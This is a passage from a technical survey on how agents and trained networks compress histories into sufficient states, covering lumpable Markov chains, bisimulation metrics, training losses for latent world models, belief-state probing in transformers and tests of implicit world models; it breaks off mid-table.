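In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026), Feng, Zheng and colleagues try to learn such reduced representations from camera images. They treat the world state as a list of factors, such as the position of a cube and the orientation of a robot's gripper, and assume a diagram of which factors affect which. For each task, they keep the factors that directly affect the reward and the factors from one step earlier that directly affect those.

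This definition can leave out a factor the agent needs to predict its rewards. Suppose a dial sets a heater, the heater warms a room, and the reward depends on the room's temperature. The definition keeps the temperature and the heater but leaves out the dial, although the dial affects later rewards. To predict rewards arbitrarily far ahead, one would have to trace influences backwards until no new factor appeared.

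In practice, their system starts with the internal vector of an existing world model, DreamerV3, and learns a mask that suppresses the parts that are irrelevant to the task. It also collects its own data by choosing movements whose results depend on hidden factors, such as lifting two cubes to find out which is heavier.

Feng and colleagues tested the representation on a simulated stacking task, where they knew the true state. They checked how well a linear formula could recover each factor of that state from the learned vector. The positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper matched parts of the vector almost one to one. The formulas did not recover the cubes' size, which never changed, or whether the gripper was open or closed. The failure to recover the gripper's state is a reason to be cautious about calling the representation sufficient, because a robot can't lift a cube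 with an open gripper. But the robot may be able to work out this state from its recent actions, or the vector may contain it in a form that a linear formula misses.

The choice of factors also changed the robot's behaviour. A policy that received only positions learned to pick up one cube and place it on the other. A policy that also received orientations learned to rotate one cube directly onto the other when they were close together.

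On simulated manipulation and movement tasks, the system usually learned better policies than the alternatives, but it did worse than TD-MPC2, a competing method, on a difficult reaching task. After training on tasks such as unlocking a door and opening a drawer, it learned the new task of opening a door more successfully than the other systems. In tests of generalisation, it often scored about 90% as well as an agent given the true state. Removing the mask hurt these results more than removing any other part of the world model's objective, which suggests that leaving out irrelevant factors helps with transfer.

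### What happens when the task changes

These smaller partitions may no longer be sufficient if the task changes. One class was enough for the three boxes because pressing was always best. If someone adds a second button that immediately gives 5 points in every box, the agent should press the new button at boxes A and B and the old one at box C. An agent that has merged the boxes can't make this choice, and it has no record in memory of what it lost.

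A similar problem appears in MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of a game. Grimm and colleagues see value equivalence as one of the principles behind its success. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model predicts values poorly for unfamiliar policies. Even for MuZero's own policy, the model's errors grow quickly as it predicts further ahead, which shows that training a model towards value equivalence does not guarantee that it will be value equivalent. The study suggests that a model trained to predict more than values might generalise better when data are scarce.

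If the designer knows the possible tasks in advance, the agent can prepare for all of them. Sakcak and colleagues proved that a memory supports several policies exactly when it comes from a sufficient partition that separates any two histories for which at least one of the policies chooses different actions. The gap navigation tree, for example, supports a separate policy for each corner. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees for tasks drawn from a given distribution. The system by Feng and colleagues can add factors when a task requires them, but it then has to learn from new experience.

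None of these methods prepares an agent for every task. In a deterministic world, an agent that must be able to work out the total reward of any sequence of actions, for any assignment of rewards to sensations, needs the full minimal sufficient partition. If some sequence of actions can distinguish two states, the shortest such sequence produces the same sensations from both until the last step. When only one of the two final sensations earns a reward, the totals differ, so the agent must keep the two states separate. It can use fewer classes only by giving up some tasks.

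### Models of the world, the agent and both together

The agent may also need fewer classes if it never takes some of the available actions. So far, it has had to keep every distinction that some possible course of action would reveal. Baltieri and colleagues examine what changes when it must keep only the distinctions revealed by courses of action it might actually take.

They distinguish three kinds of model. An *environment model* predicts what the agent will sense if it takes given actions. An *agent model* predicts what the agent will do if it receives given sensations. A *joint model* predicts the actions and sensations that will occur when the agent and its environment interact. Each has its own causal states, because two histories can lead to the same predictions in one model and different predictions in another.

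Their example is the world with one hidden bit, which the agent can reset by a coin flip or hold. If readings are wrong 10% of the time, a run of 1s after a reset raises the probability that the bit is 1 to 0.9, then 0.988, then 0.9986, and so on. The environment model needs infinitely many states because it has to allow for any number of holds.

Baltieri and colleagues then connect this world to a simple controller that resets the bit and holds once. If the reading after this hold is 1, the controller holds once more before resetting again. If the reading is 0, it resets immediately. The joint model has five states.

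| State | Next action | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to reset | reset | irrelevant | 0.5 | "first hold, after 1" or "first hold, after 0" |
| First hold, after 1 | hold | 0.9 | 0.82 | "second hold, after 1, 1" if the reading is 1, otherwise "ready to reset" |
| First hold, after 0 | hold | 0.1 | 0.18 | "second hold, after 0, 1" if the reading is 1, otherwise "ready to reset" |
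| Second hold, after 1, 1 | hold | 0.988 | 0.890 | "ready to reset" |
| Second hold, after 0, 1 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | "ready to reset" |

The controller can still receive three readings of 1 in a row, which brings the probability that the bit is 1 to 0.9986. But it always resets the bit next, and the coin flip makes the old value irrelevant, so the model can discard all its information about the bit.

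The agent model has only three states because the controller's next actions depend on future readings and on whether it is about to reset, hold for the first time or hold for the second time. The model takes future readings as given, so it doesn't need the probability of the bit.

The joint model also answers a limited set of questions about the environment. After history h, the probability of sensation o following action a is

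P(o | h, a) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

The joint model supplies both terms on the right. If the controller never takes action a after h, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a restricted environment model that returns a failure when queried about an action the controller would not take, and continues to return it from then on. In this example it has six states, the five in the table and one for failures. They proved that such a model has at most one more state than the joint model.

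For example, two different histories can both leave the controller ready to reset. In the first, the readings since the last reset were 1 and 0, so the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the second, both readings were 0, and the probability that the bit is 1 is only 0.012. If the controller held now, the next reading would be 1 with probability 0.5 after the first history and 0.11 after the second. The restricted model puts both histories in the same state and can't be used to predict that reading. This doesn't matter while the controller stays the same, but a designer couldn't use the model to find out whether a longer hold would be useful.

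The same problem can affect a model trained on records of one agent's behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from such records may describe the agent and its environment together, and may be of little use for predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently. Anyone looking for a world model inside a trained network should therefore first ask which of the three kinds of model its internal states belong to.

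The saving also depends on the controller *never* taking the other actions. If it usually follows the same rule but has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the other action at each step, every sequence of holds is possible, and an exact model again needs infinitely many states.

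## Approximate sufficiency and the training losses that aim at it

The partitions described so far had to preserve predictions exactly. In a noisy world, two states can then share a class only if certain probabilities are exactly equal, and measured probabilities almost never are. A designer who wants a small model usually has to accept merges that are slightly wrong, and needs a way to calculate how much each merge worsens the predictions.

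### Why exact merging is brittle

A *Markov chain* is a world without actions in which the present state fixes the probabilities of the next state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain *lumpable* for a partition if the present class fixes the probabilities of the next class in the same way, so that an observer who tracks the classes can forget the states. Their theorem, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates, is that a chain is lumpable exactly when

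P(C | s) = P(C | s′)

for any two states s and s′ in the same class and every class C. Here P(C | s) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in C. If the world has actions, the equation must hold for each action. In a deterministic world every such probability is 0 or 1, and the condition reduces to sufficiency. As before, a separate requirement has to keep states with different sensations apart.

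The same paper gives an example in which the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow are equally likely to be followed by sun, so they can be merged into "bad weather". But *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property, and *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008) observes that in practice the condition for preserving it never holds exactly.

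Suppose two corridors look alike and each leads to either a warm room or a cold room, where the agent then stays. The first corridor leads to the warm room with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.11. The agent can't merge the corridors, even though it would need thousands of trips to notice the difference. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, make the same objection to exact bisimulation. The probabilities in a model usually come from experiments, and a small change in an estimate can separate two states that belong together.

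The simplest measure of a merge's inaccuracy is its *lumping error*, the difference between the two sides of the equation, which is 0.01 for the corridors. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) calls a chain ε-lumpable if no such difference exceeds ε. The total error can be large even when ε is small, because the differences add up over many classes. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) gives a series of examples for a related condition, in which n states merge into n/2 classes and ε is 1/n. As n grows, ε approaches zero, but the total error stays at 1/4.

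### The price of a merge in bits

Another measure of how much merging states worsens prediction is the increase in *log loss*. At each step, the predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. In the even process, state A produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and state B always produces 1. A predictor that merges the two states can do no better than give 1 a probability of 2/3 at every step.

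| State | Share of the time | Average loss, states separate | Average loss, states merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1 | 1.085 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 0.585 |
| Both | 1 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

More than three quarters of the 0.252-bit increase comes from state B, where a 0 cannot occur but the merged predictor gives it probability 1/3.

How much the loss rises when states A and B are merged depends on how often the distinction between them matters. Let p be the probability of a 0 in state A, and let H(p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) shows that the loss is H(p)/(2 − p) when the states are separate. When they are merged, it is H(p/(2 − p)). If p is 0.01, merging raises the loss from 0.0406 to 0.0456 bits per symbol. A 0 still never occurs in state B, but drawing the distinction lowers the loss by only 0.005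 bits per symbol, so a network that learns by reducing its loss gains very little from drawing it.

### The information bottleneck

Instead of pricing one merge at a time, a designer can set a price for memory and look for the best set of states at that price. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, do this with the *information bottleneck*. They assign pasts to states R so as to maximise

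I[R; future] − λ I[past; R].

The *mutual information* I[X; Y] is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The first term therefore measures prediction and the second measures memory. The parameter λ is the number of bits of prediction that each bit of memory must add to be worth keeping.

For the even process, the whole future reveals the present state, because the number of 1s before the next 0 is even in state A and odd in state B. Keeping the two states separate takes 0.918 bits of memory and provides 0.918 bits about the future, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is below 1. If only the next symbol counts, the same memory provides just 0.252 bits. A designer who looks only one step ahead therefore undervalues the distinction and, given a choice between keeping the states and merging them, would merge them once λ exceeds 0.27.

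In general, the best assignment is a matter of degree. The probability of assigning a past to state ρ is proportional to

P(ρ) exp(−D/λ),

where D measures how far the true future after that past differs from the future that ρ predicts. A high λ blurs the states together, until only one remains. As λ falls towards zero, each past goes to a single state, and Still and colleagues proved that the result is the partition into causal states.

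When λ is exactly 0, recovering the causal states is no longer guaranteed, because the objective does not penalise memory and storing the complete history scores as well as storing the causal state. Still and colleagues conclude that maximising predictive information alone does not recover the causal states. The same applies to a neural network whose loss rewards only prediction. Low loss is evidence that the network has kept the distinctions it needs, but the loss does not penalise it for keeping others.

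Accepting some error saves more memory for some processes than for others. For the repeating sequence 0011, the four causal states take two bits of memory. The best two-state model takes one bit and captures one of the two bits of predictive information. It predicts whether the next two symbols will be the same or different, but not which of the two possible pairs will occur. In another example, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With histories of three symbols, this process has eight causal states. A model with four states captures half of the predictive information with a third of the memory.

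The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known. When they are estimated from a short sample, chance patterns look like structure and the method finds too many states. Still and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each state, about 0.023 bits in their tests on 100 symbols. With this penalty, the method chose three states for the even process, which is correct for histories of three symbols because after 111 the process could be in either A or B. Their method is for an observer who watches without acting, so it does not predict what would happen under actions nobody took.

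### Distances between states

If the agent earns rewards, a merge can also be priced by the reward at stake. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance, called a *bisimulation metric*. In its usual form, the distance satisfies

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) ],

where r is the reward and γ the factor for each step of delay. W is the lowest cost of turning the distribution of next states after s into the one after s′, if moving a unit of probability from x to y costs d(x, y). The distance appears on both sides, so one starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances settle. A distance of zero means that the states are bisimilar, with rewards in place of sensations.

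Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in the warm room and no reward elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The distance between the two rooms is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Turning the first corridor's outcomes into the second's requires moving 0.01 of probability from the cold room to the warm one. The distance between the corridors is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. Their values, 0.90 and 0.99, also differ by 0.09.

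The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. The proof is by induction on the number of steps ahead. If values n steps ahead differ by no more than the current distances, then moving probability from x to y changes the expected value by no more than the probability moved times the distance from x to y. The values n + 1 steps ahead therefore differ by no more than the next round of distances. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same induction to compare states in two different worlds.

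The bound also covers merging states. If all the states in each class are within distance D of one another and the smaller model averages over each class, its values are wrong by at most D/(1 − γ), because each step adds an error of at most D and later errors are discounted. This limit is 10D when γ = 0.9 and 100D when γ = 0.99.

A variant called the *lax* bisimulation metric lets an action in one state match a different action in the other. In the smell corridor, with smell as the reward, it puts cells −1 and 1 at distance zero, because moving left from one matches moving right from the other. This is harmless for comparing values, but an agent that merged the two cells could no longer predict what it would smell after moving left.

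Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, extend these distances to agents that value later rewards as much as immediate ones. When γ = 1, the formula no longer determines the distance. For example, if two states give no reward and never change, any number satisfies it. Zurek and colleagues instead define the distance as the value of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher then picks an action in the other state and chooses how to pair the possible outcomes. The challenger receives the difference in reward, and the game continues from one of the pairs. This distance is unique but may be infinite, as it is between the warm room and the cold one. They proved that it bounds differences in optimal total reward when those totals are finite. For agents that maximise average reward, they proved a similar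 bound on relative values, provided the best achievable average is the same from every starting state.

### Which guarantees survive when the agent has only its history

Lumpability and bisimulation metrics compare world states, which an agent with limited sensors cannot see. Their guarantees still hold if the agent's belief states replace world states. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an exact belief state and a correct model are enough to compute optimal values for any reward that depends on the hidden state. But there may be infinitely many belief states, so a designer has to compress them or the histories that produce them.

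An *approximate information state*, a concept that *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) takes from Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), is a summary of the history that meets two conditions for every history and action:

- the summary predicts the expected reward to within ε;
- the summary predicts the distribution of the next summary to within δ.

If both errors are zero, the agent can plan with the summary as well as with its full history. Otherwise the errors accumulate with each step. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves for teams of agents that the value error at step t is at most

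(T − t + 1)(ε + L δ),

where T is the last step and L limits how quickly values can change as the summary changes. If ε and L δ are both 0.01 and 50 steps remain, the error is at most one point. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) bounds the loss for an agent that acts indefinitely and prepares for the worst outcome instead of the average one. For agents of this kind, *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) shows how to obtain a suitable summary by rounding the hidden states to a grid. A finer grid reduces ε and δ in proportion to its spacing.

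The conditions are demanding because they cover every history. In the world with one hidden bit whose readings are wrong 10% of the time, an exact predictor has to keep d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset, however large it becomes. Suppose the agent keeps only the values from −3 to 3 and stays at 3 when another 1 arrives. Stopping at 3 barely changes the prediction of the next reading, because the probability of a 1 is already 0.8989 when d is 3 and never exceeds 0.9. But after a hundred 1s and then three 0s, the agent's memory is back at 0, so it predicts a 1 with probability 0.5, although the true probability is still almost 0.9.

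No finite memory avoids such errors. For some m, it must be in the same state after m readings of 1 as after some larger number. If m readings of 0 follow, the true probability is 0.5 in one case and at least 0.82 in the other, so a single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.16 in one of them. But such histories are rare. During a long hold on a bit that is 1, the seven-state memory is at 0 or below only about 0.14% of the time, so it predicts well on average without meeting any strict bound. The losses used to train networks are also averages over data, so a low loss is little evidence of accuracy on rare histories.

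### What each training loss preserves

Engineers usually train an *encoder*, which turns the history into a latent state z, together with a *predictor*, which takes z and an action and outputs the next latent state. The loss determines which distinctions z has to preserve. To compare losses, suppose the encoder could see which cell the left–right body occupies in the smell corridor. The table shows, for each loss, the coarsest partition of the five cells that minimizes it.

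| Training loss | Coarsest partition |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the present smell | {−2, 2} and {−1, 0, 1} |
| Predict the next latent state | all five cells together |
| Pick the true next latent state from decoys | each cell on its own |
| Predict the action from two successive latent states | {−2, 1}, {−1, 2} and {0} |

Only the contrastive loss, which uses decoys, requires the five classes that the agent needs here, and it can fail in other ways.

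**Reconstruction.** The network has to reproduce the present sensation from z. States with different sensations must therefore stay separate, but cells 0 and 1 can merge because they smell the same. Many world models, including DreamerV3, add a loss for predicting the next latent state. The two losses correspond to the two requirements in the definition of a sufficient refinement. If both were zero in a deterministic world, z would separate every pair of states that the minimal partition separates.

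A model trained to reconstruct its input would probably draw many other distinctions too, since reconstruction ignores relevance. A flickering screen that fills most of the image accounts for most of the loss. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this with a model in the style of DreamerV3. Four slowly changing quantities mattered for the task, but a distracting pattern that varied much more dominated the image. A linear formula could still recover the four quantities from the image with an R² of about 0.85, where R² is the share of the variation recovered. From the model's latent state, the R² was only 0.10 when the model was also trained to predict a single value that depended on the four quantities, and 0.765 when it was trained to predict all four. As Vakalis increased the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of quantities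 in the latent state also rose from one to four. These targets were linear combinations of known quantities, and a nonlinear reward might constrain several quantities at once.

**Predicting the next latent state.** Write z for the present latent state, z′ for the encoding of what the agent senses next, and f for the predictor. The loss is the average of

‖f(z, a) − z′‖².

This loss expresses only the sufficiency condition, so the encoder can bring it to zero by giving every history the same z, which puts all states in one class. To prevent this *representation collapse*, designers add another term, such as a reconstruction loss, a reward prediction or a requirement that z vary. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict representations instead of pixels, may also hold the target encoder fixed during each update or let it change only slowly.

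This loss favours dropping noise. The predictor cannot predict a random lamp's colour, so encoding it only adds error. But a term that only requires z to vary does not specify what z should contain. For example, a latent state that encodes only a wall clock varies and is easy to predict, but contains nothing about the agent's cell. The network may use much of its capacity to encode such predictable but irrelevant background.

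**Contrastive prediction** trains the network to distinguish the true next latent state from several decoys. If every state has the same z, the network can do no better than chance, so a complete collapse gives a high loss. With eight candidates (the true state and seven decoys), that loss is three bits.

The choice of decoys determines which distinctions the network must encode. If they come from other buildings, the network can recognise the true successor by the wallpaper without tracking the agent's position. If they come from the same episode, anything that stays constant throughout it, such as which city the agent is in, does not help identify the successor and may be lost from z. Once the network picks correctly every time, the loss does not reward encoding anything more.

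An action-prediction loss trains the network to predict the agent's action from the latent states immediately before and after it. This favours information about what the agent can change and does not reward encoding a clock or a lamp that changes at random. A constant z cannot predict the action as long as the agent's actions vary.

In the corridor, three repeating labels are enough to identify every move. If the cells are numbered 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 from left to right, a move to the right always goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Staying at 1 means the agent has hit the left wall, and staying at 2 means it has hit the right wall. But this labelling merges cell −2, which smells, with cell 1, which doesn't. The loss can also omit things the agent has to predict but cannot control, such as an approaching car.

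Most videos contain no record of the actions behind them, so latent-action models infer a variable that explains the change from one frame to the next. Kim points out that this variable need not correspond to a motor command. It may describe, for example, the movement of an object, so a robot still has to learn how the variable relates to its own actions.

### Tests of latent world models in 2026

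Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, asked whether models that control a system well also predict it well. They call a latent model *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

- encoding the state after an action gives the same result as predicting it from the encoding of the earlier state;
- different world states have different encodings.

The first condition is sufficiency, and the second is stricter than prediction requires. For example, a model of the turning body that merged the corridor's mirror-image states would be unfaithful even though it predicted every smell correctly.

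They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a JEPA-style model that learns without rewards, on three simulated systems, including CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They measured *latent rollout consistency*, the R² between the latent states a model predicted several steps ahead and those it later encoded from its observations. The table gives the averages for CartPole when the models received the exact positions and velocities.

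| Model | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |

With camera images, TD-MPC2's consistency after 10 steps was 29.6%, although it still controlled the pole well. LeWM's was 96.7%, but its reward fell to 151. Part of the difficulty was that a single image does not show velocity. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities, TD-MPC2's consistency rose to 80.8%. LeWM's rose to 99.6%, but its reward reached only 178, probably because swinging the pole up requires planning over more steps than the model could predict accurately.

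An input can also be too hard for a network to learn from even when it determines the state completely. In another test, they passed the exact state through reversible nonlinear layers, which changed how the input looked but preserved its information. LeWM solved CartPole with one such layer and failed with two.

They conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This fits the results for camera images, but with exact states LeWM solved CartPole with almost perfect consistency and small decoding errors, which is nearly a counterexample to their conclusion. Low consistency is hard to interpret by itself. In one of their simulations, the dynamics were exact and only the encoder was noisy, and consistency still collapsed over 30 steps, even though the reward could stay high and the true state remained easy to decode. They present their results as counterexamples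 to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and they tested only simple deterministic systems.

Vakalis found that a network can also fail to learn information because using it would barely reduce the loss. In one environment, a hidden coefficient affected the relation between successive observations. A network could estimate the coefficient only by accumulating evidence over an episode, and using that estimate would have reduced the next-token loss by about 0.3%. A model trained only to predict the next token did not learn the coefficient. When Vakalis added a separate loss for predicting it, the same kind of model learned it from the same data in the same number of training steps. This was an exploratory analysis of a single environment, but the result is what we would expect from the even process with p = 0.01, where an absolute distinction has almost no effect on the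 loss.

A larger reduction in loss does not guarantee that a network will use a particular source of information either. Vakalis also built a variable that a model could read from single frames or infer from changes over time, and measured how much removing each source raised the loss. The model relied on the frames even when removing the temporal information would have raised the loss more. Without reconstruction, the model did learn the variable from changes over time, with an R² of 0.90.

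Kim argues on theoretical grounds that a latent state has to be judged by its purpose, because a state sufficient for one purpose may not be sufficient for another. A state that predicts observations may be useless for choosing actions. If its predictions are exact under every course of action, this can happen only if the reward depends on something the agent never senses, because predicting sensations that reveal the reward also predicts the reward. In practice, trained networks predict only approximately, so this can happen even when sensations reveal the reward, since the state may miss a small detail in an image that decides which action is best.

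Kim warns about passive prediction much as Baltieri and colleagues warn about records of a single agent's behaviour. If every driver in a set of videos brakes at red lights, for example, a model can predict the videos perfectly without representing whether a car is coming from the side. More videos of the same kind would not help, because the model needs either data in which drivers act differently or assumptions about causes that the videos cannot confirm.

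## Which distinctions trained networks draw

To determine which histories a network distinguishes, researchers either look for the relevant information in its internal activity or check whether its outputs are alike for equivalent histories. A low training loss is not enough to show this. Most of these experiments use *sequence models*, which take no actions and only predict the next symbol, or *token*, from the tokens so far.

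### Belief states inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each input token. Every layer adds to this list, which is called the *residual stream*. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the residual stream contains the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far.

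Researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. As tokens arrive, an ideal observer's belief jumps from point to point. For Mess3, the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network is unlikely to reproduce this pattern by accident.

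The transformer saw only tokens, never the hidden states. After training, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream at the last layer and used linear regression to fit the formula

b ≈ W a + c,

where a is the list of 64 numbers, b is the ideal observer's belief, and the regression chooses the matrix W and the vector c. The fitted beliefs reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that mean nothing, so they ran several checks:

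- When they fitted the formula on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same.
- When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted beliefs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.
- The fit was poor early in training and improved as the network's loss fell.

Mess3 can't show whether a network draws distinctions that matter only beyond the next token. Histories that lead to different beliefs in Mess3 also lead to different predictions of the next token, so a network that predicted only one token ahead would still have to separate them. In other processes, two histories can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. One of the paper's examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Suppose an observer arrives at an unknown point in the pattern and sees two tokens. If they are 0, 1, the random bit must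 come next. If they are 1, 0, the next token is equally likely to be the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next token is 0 with probability 1/2 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 0, 1, and is 0 with probability 1/4 if the observer saw 1, 0.

Training on the next token can still teach a network to separate such histories, because the difference affects a token the network must predict later. A recurrent network, which carries a running memory, must keep the distinction to predict perfectly. Shai and colleagues point out that the argument is less clear for a transformer, which can access earlier tokens directly instead of storing what they implied.

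They tested this with the process, familiar from the information bottleneck, in which every third bit indicates whether the two random bits before it differ. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear formula could not recover these beliefs from any single layer of the trained transformer, but it could from all the layers combined. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The final layer only has to produce the next-token prediction, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction.

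A good fit shows that histories with different beliefs produce different activations, so the network draws enough distinctions. It does not show that the network draws the fewest possible, because the rest of the residual stream could encode other information about the past, which would give histories with the same belief different activations.

Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer uses these beliefs to make its predictions. The processes they studied had at most five hidden states and three tokens. They expect that a process as complex as natural language would have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs.

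### From small processes to text

Later studies looked at how a transformer computes its beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention combines information from all the earlier tokens at once, by adding a weighted sum of their contributions to the residual stream. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that transformers trained on Mess3 produce one fractal just after attention, which does not match the ideal beliefs, and a different one at the final layer, which does. Someone who examined only the intermediate stage might therefore wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the beliefs.

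*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the experiment to two processes that each receive the other's output as input. After a transformer had trained for 50,000 steps to predict both outputs, a linear formula applied to the transformer's activations could recover the beliefs about each process separately, with an R² of at least 0.992.

Separate beliefs about two processes can take far fewer numbers than one joint belief. If each process has three hidden states, a joint belief covers nine pairs of states and takes eight independent numbers, while two separate beliefs take four in total. The separate beliefs lose no information if the starting states are independent and the observer sees everything the processes exchange. A good linear fit to the separate beliefs does not by itself prove that the network uses the smaller code, since a linear formula could also compute them by adding up probabilities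 from the joint belief.

The evidence from realistic text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, to steer the generation of natural-looking documents, and trained a model on them. A linear formula applied to the model's activations recovered an ideal observer's belief about the hidden state with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The most probable state under the recovered belief was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

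The study also shows that naming the current state is a weak test of whether a model's activations contain the belief, because a control model whose activations did not contain it could still identify the state more often than chance. After many tokens from the same state, even an observer who doesn't know how the states follow one another can usually recognise it. Knowing their order helps most when the text is ambiguous.

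### Tests based on valid continuations

Another approach uses only the network's outputs, not its activations. Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two strings are equivalent if every continuation is valid after both or after neither. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this equivalence into two tests for sequence models.

Suppose the smell corridor forbids moves into its walls, and a sequence of moves is valid if it makes none. The next move can be left or right from both cell 0 and cell 1, so a test that checks only whether the model's next move is legal cannot show whether the model distinguishes these cells. A longer continuation can, because "right, right" is valid from cell 0 but not from cell 1, and "left, left, left" is valid from cell 1 but not from cell 0. Vafa and colleagues define the *Myhill–Nerode boundary* of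 two states as the continuations that separate them in this way and contain no shorter continuation that also does.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and compares the true boundary with the one the model implies. *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model recovers, and *precision* is the share of the model's boundary that is correct. Since most sequence models give every continuation some probability, the tester must choose how probable a continuation has to be to count as accepted, and the scores depend on that choice.

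The best-known application used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. Transformers trained on these directions almost always proposed legal turns but did poorly on the new tests. A street map reconstructed from one model's output contained streets that do not exist, and forced detours made the models much less reliable.

A model can fail the compression test and still predict its training data well. A shortest route never doubles back, so when two shortest routes reach the same junction from different sides, different turns can follow them in the training data, even though the map allows the same turns after both. An exact predictor of shortest routes would treat the two histories differently and fail the test. It would fail because it models the drivers as well as the streets, while the test compares it with the streets alone.

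*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a simpler requirement. A model is *sound* if it chooses a valid move after every valid sequence that can continue. This definition also covers worlds that no finite automaton can describe, such as sequences of brackets nested to any depth. A single valid sequence after which the model chooses an invalid move disproves soundness, but failing to find such a sequence does not prove it.

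Soundness requires fewer distinctions than the tests by Vafa and colleagues. In the corridor with forbidden moves, a model that knows its starting cell needs to track only three classes:

- in {−2, 1}, it moves right;
- in {−1, 2}, it moves left;
- in {0}, it can do either.

These moves are always legal, and the current class and the move determine the next class. The model never makes an illegal move, although it can't distinguish cell −2 from cell 1. It would fail the distinction test, because "left" is legal from cell 1 but not from cell −2.

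### Hidden state in graphical interfaces

Some recent world models predict what a phone or computer screen will show after a tap or keystroke, so that an AI agent can try out actions in simulation. Many of them receive only the current screen and the action. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests what happens when the graphical user interface (GUI) on the screen and the action aren't enough to predict the next screen. For example, if the user pastes text, the result depends on the clipboard, which the screen usually doesn't show.

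The benchmark, StateAliasBench, contains 800 pairs of histories from real Android apps. The two histories in a pair end with the same screen and the same next action, but differ in hidden state and in result. The hidden state is of four kinds: stored items (such as files), the clipboard, the order of a list, and timers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both results correctly.

In the paper's theory, two histories belong to the same class if they end with the same screen and give the same probabilities for the next screen after every action under consideration. Any summary of the history that predicts the next screen when combined with the present one must draw at least these distinctions. But the definition covers only one step, so its classes can be too coarse for an agent that has to keep predicting. Suppose two histories end at the home screen and differ only in which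 folder holds a file. The file manager opens on a list of folders that looks the same in both cases, so no single tap reveals the file's location, and the two histories share a class. Opening the file manager and then one of the two folders reveals the difference.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that one of the two tested models, Code2World-8B, predicted correctly.

| Information given to the model | Stored items | Clipboard | List order | Timers |
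|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
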